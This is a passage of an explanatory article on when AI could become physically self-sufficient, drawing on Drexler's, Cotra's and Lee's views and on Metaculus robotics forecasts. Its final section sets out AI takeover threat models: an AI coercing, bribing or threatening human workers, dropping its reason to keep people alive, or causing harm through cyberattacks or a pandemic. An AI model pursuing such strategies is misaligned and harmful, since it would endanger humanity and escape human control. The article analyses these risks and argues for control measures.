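Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, agrees that specialised machines will do most of the work, but he expects AI to remove many of the remaining human jobs in factories by designing better machines. He argues that these jobs exist because companies designed the factories around people. In *Toward deep automation*, he calls humanoids needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for mass production.

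In Drexler's account, the bottleneck is engineering time. A production line may need hundreds of different devices, and designing each one is expensive. AI could design them to suit the machine tools and 3D printers that will make their parts, then write the programs for those tools. Drexler cites one Chinese company's claim that using AI to help engineer a toy, a chess-playing robot arm, cut the cost from about $40,000 to $1,000.

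If Drexler is right, counting humanoids is a poor way to measure progress towards closure, because output could grow enormously with few of them. But he expects the system to use human labour "when needed". His argument shows how the remaining human work could become very small, but self-sufficiency requires it to reach zero.

### Would a few thousand people be enough?

Cotra asked Lee about a milestone short of full autonomy, in which AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces while millions of robots do most of the physical work. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also predict that AI-directed human labour will come before autonomous factories.

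Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough. Lee first guesses tens of millions, then says he doesn't know, but he is confident the number is more than thousands because the jobs are so scattered.

The number of people needed depends on how often each site needs a person and how urgently. Suppose AI relies on 100,000 mines, power stations and factories. If each needs one person on duty at all times, and each worker does 40 hours a week, that takes 420,000 people. If each needs only one day's work a month, and a worker can visit 20 sites a month, 5,000 people are enough. Better planning, spare parts on site and backup machines could turn urgent repairs into scheduled ones.

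Nobody has counted how many people AI systems currently depend on. Cotra guesses tens of millions and would like researchers to map the whole chain and track how the number changes.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and the site combines their answers. When Denain and Rivière published their study in April 2026, Metaculus opened a series of ten robotics questions with Epoch AI. These are some of the values that Metaculus showed on 5 December 2026:

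| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will robots first manage to build a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value above $100 billion before 2032? | 4.49 | 15 |
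| Will an armed force deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy 1 million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25.1% | 53 |

Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had an estimate of August 2030 from 19 forecasters in June.

The $500 billion question is most relevant to growth, because projections of millions of humanoids a year assume rapid investment. The house and computer questions are closer to Phase A, since a robot could presumably do either job with materials made by people. If robots can first build a house in August 2032, they would have less than three and a half years to learn to run mines and chip plants before Cotra's ten years end.

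With so few forecasters, one or two people can move an estimate a lot. Estimates can also shift quickly in larger groups. On an older question, the estimated chance that a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 41.9 percent in October 2025 to 74 percent in July 2026, when the question had 112 forecasters.

### What follows for AI takeover

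Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because of its link to human extinction. An AI that still needed people to make chips or do repairs would have a reason to keep some of them alive.

This protection would not restrain an AI that didn't value its own survival, or one that wrongly believed it could manage alone. Cotra expects a period when machines do nearly all the work and nobody is sure whether the last few people are replaceable, which would make such a mistake easier. A large enough stockpile would also weaken the protection. An AI that needed five years to learn to make its own chips would still depend on human chipmakers if it had one year's supply, but not if it had ten.

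Cotra thinks AI systems that still needed people for key physical tasks could plausibly take over the world and keep control, getting those people's help by manipulation or force. But if an AI needed tens of millions of workers in many countries, they could stop it by refusing to work, although they would have to act together. If it needed only a few hundred, it could bribe or threaten them individually, or rely on volunteers.

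An AI could do great harm with even less autonomy. It could launch a cyberattack or engineer a pandemic while still depending on ordinary human industry.

In her later post, Cotra divides the automation of AI production, including chips and power, into three thresholds. At "adequacy", machines can just about keep producing without people. At "parity", losing the AI would slow production more than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. By then, she argues, armies would be fully automated too, and AI systems could take over easily if they wanted to. She argues that developers should put alignment and control measures in place before AI is self-sufficient, because takeover may be possible well before any of these thresholds.
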